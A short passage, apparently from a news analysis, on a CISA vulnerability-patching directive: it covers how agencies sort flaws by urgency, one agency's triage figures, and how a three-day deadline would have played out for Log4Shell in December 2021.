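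The directive also lets agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop. The three-day deadline is more realistic because staff don't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. But this approach depends on sorting flaws correctly, and AI agents may be able to combine several that seem minor into a serious attack.

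Log4Shell on a public server would have met all four conditions. A three-day deadline from its listing in CISA's catalogue would have fallen on 13 December 2021, four days before CISA issued its emergency directive. By 13 December Apache was announcing its second corrected version, but many suppliers had not yet released their first. An agency waiting for one of those suppliers could have met the deadline only by disconnecting the product or using a mitigation.
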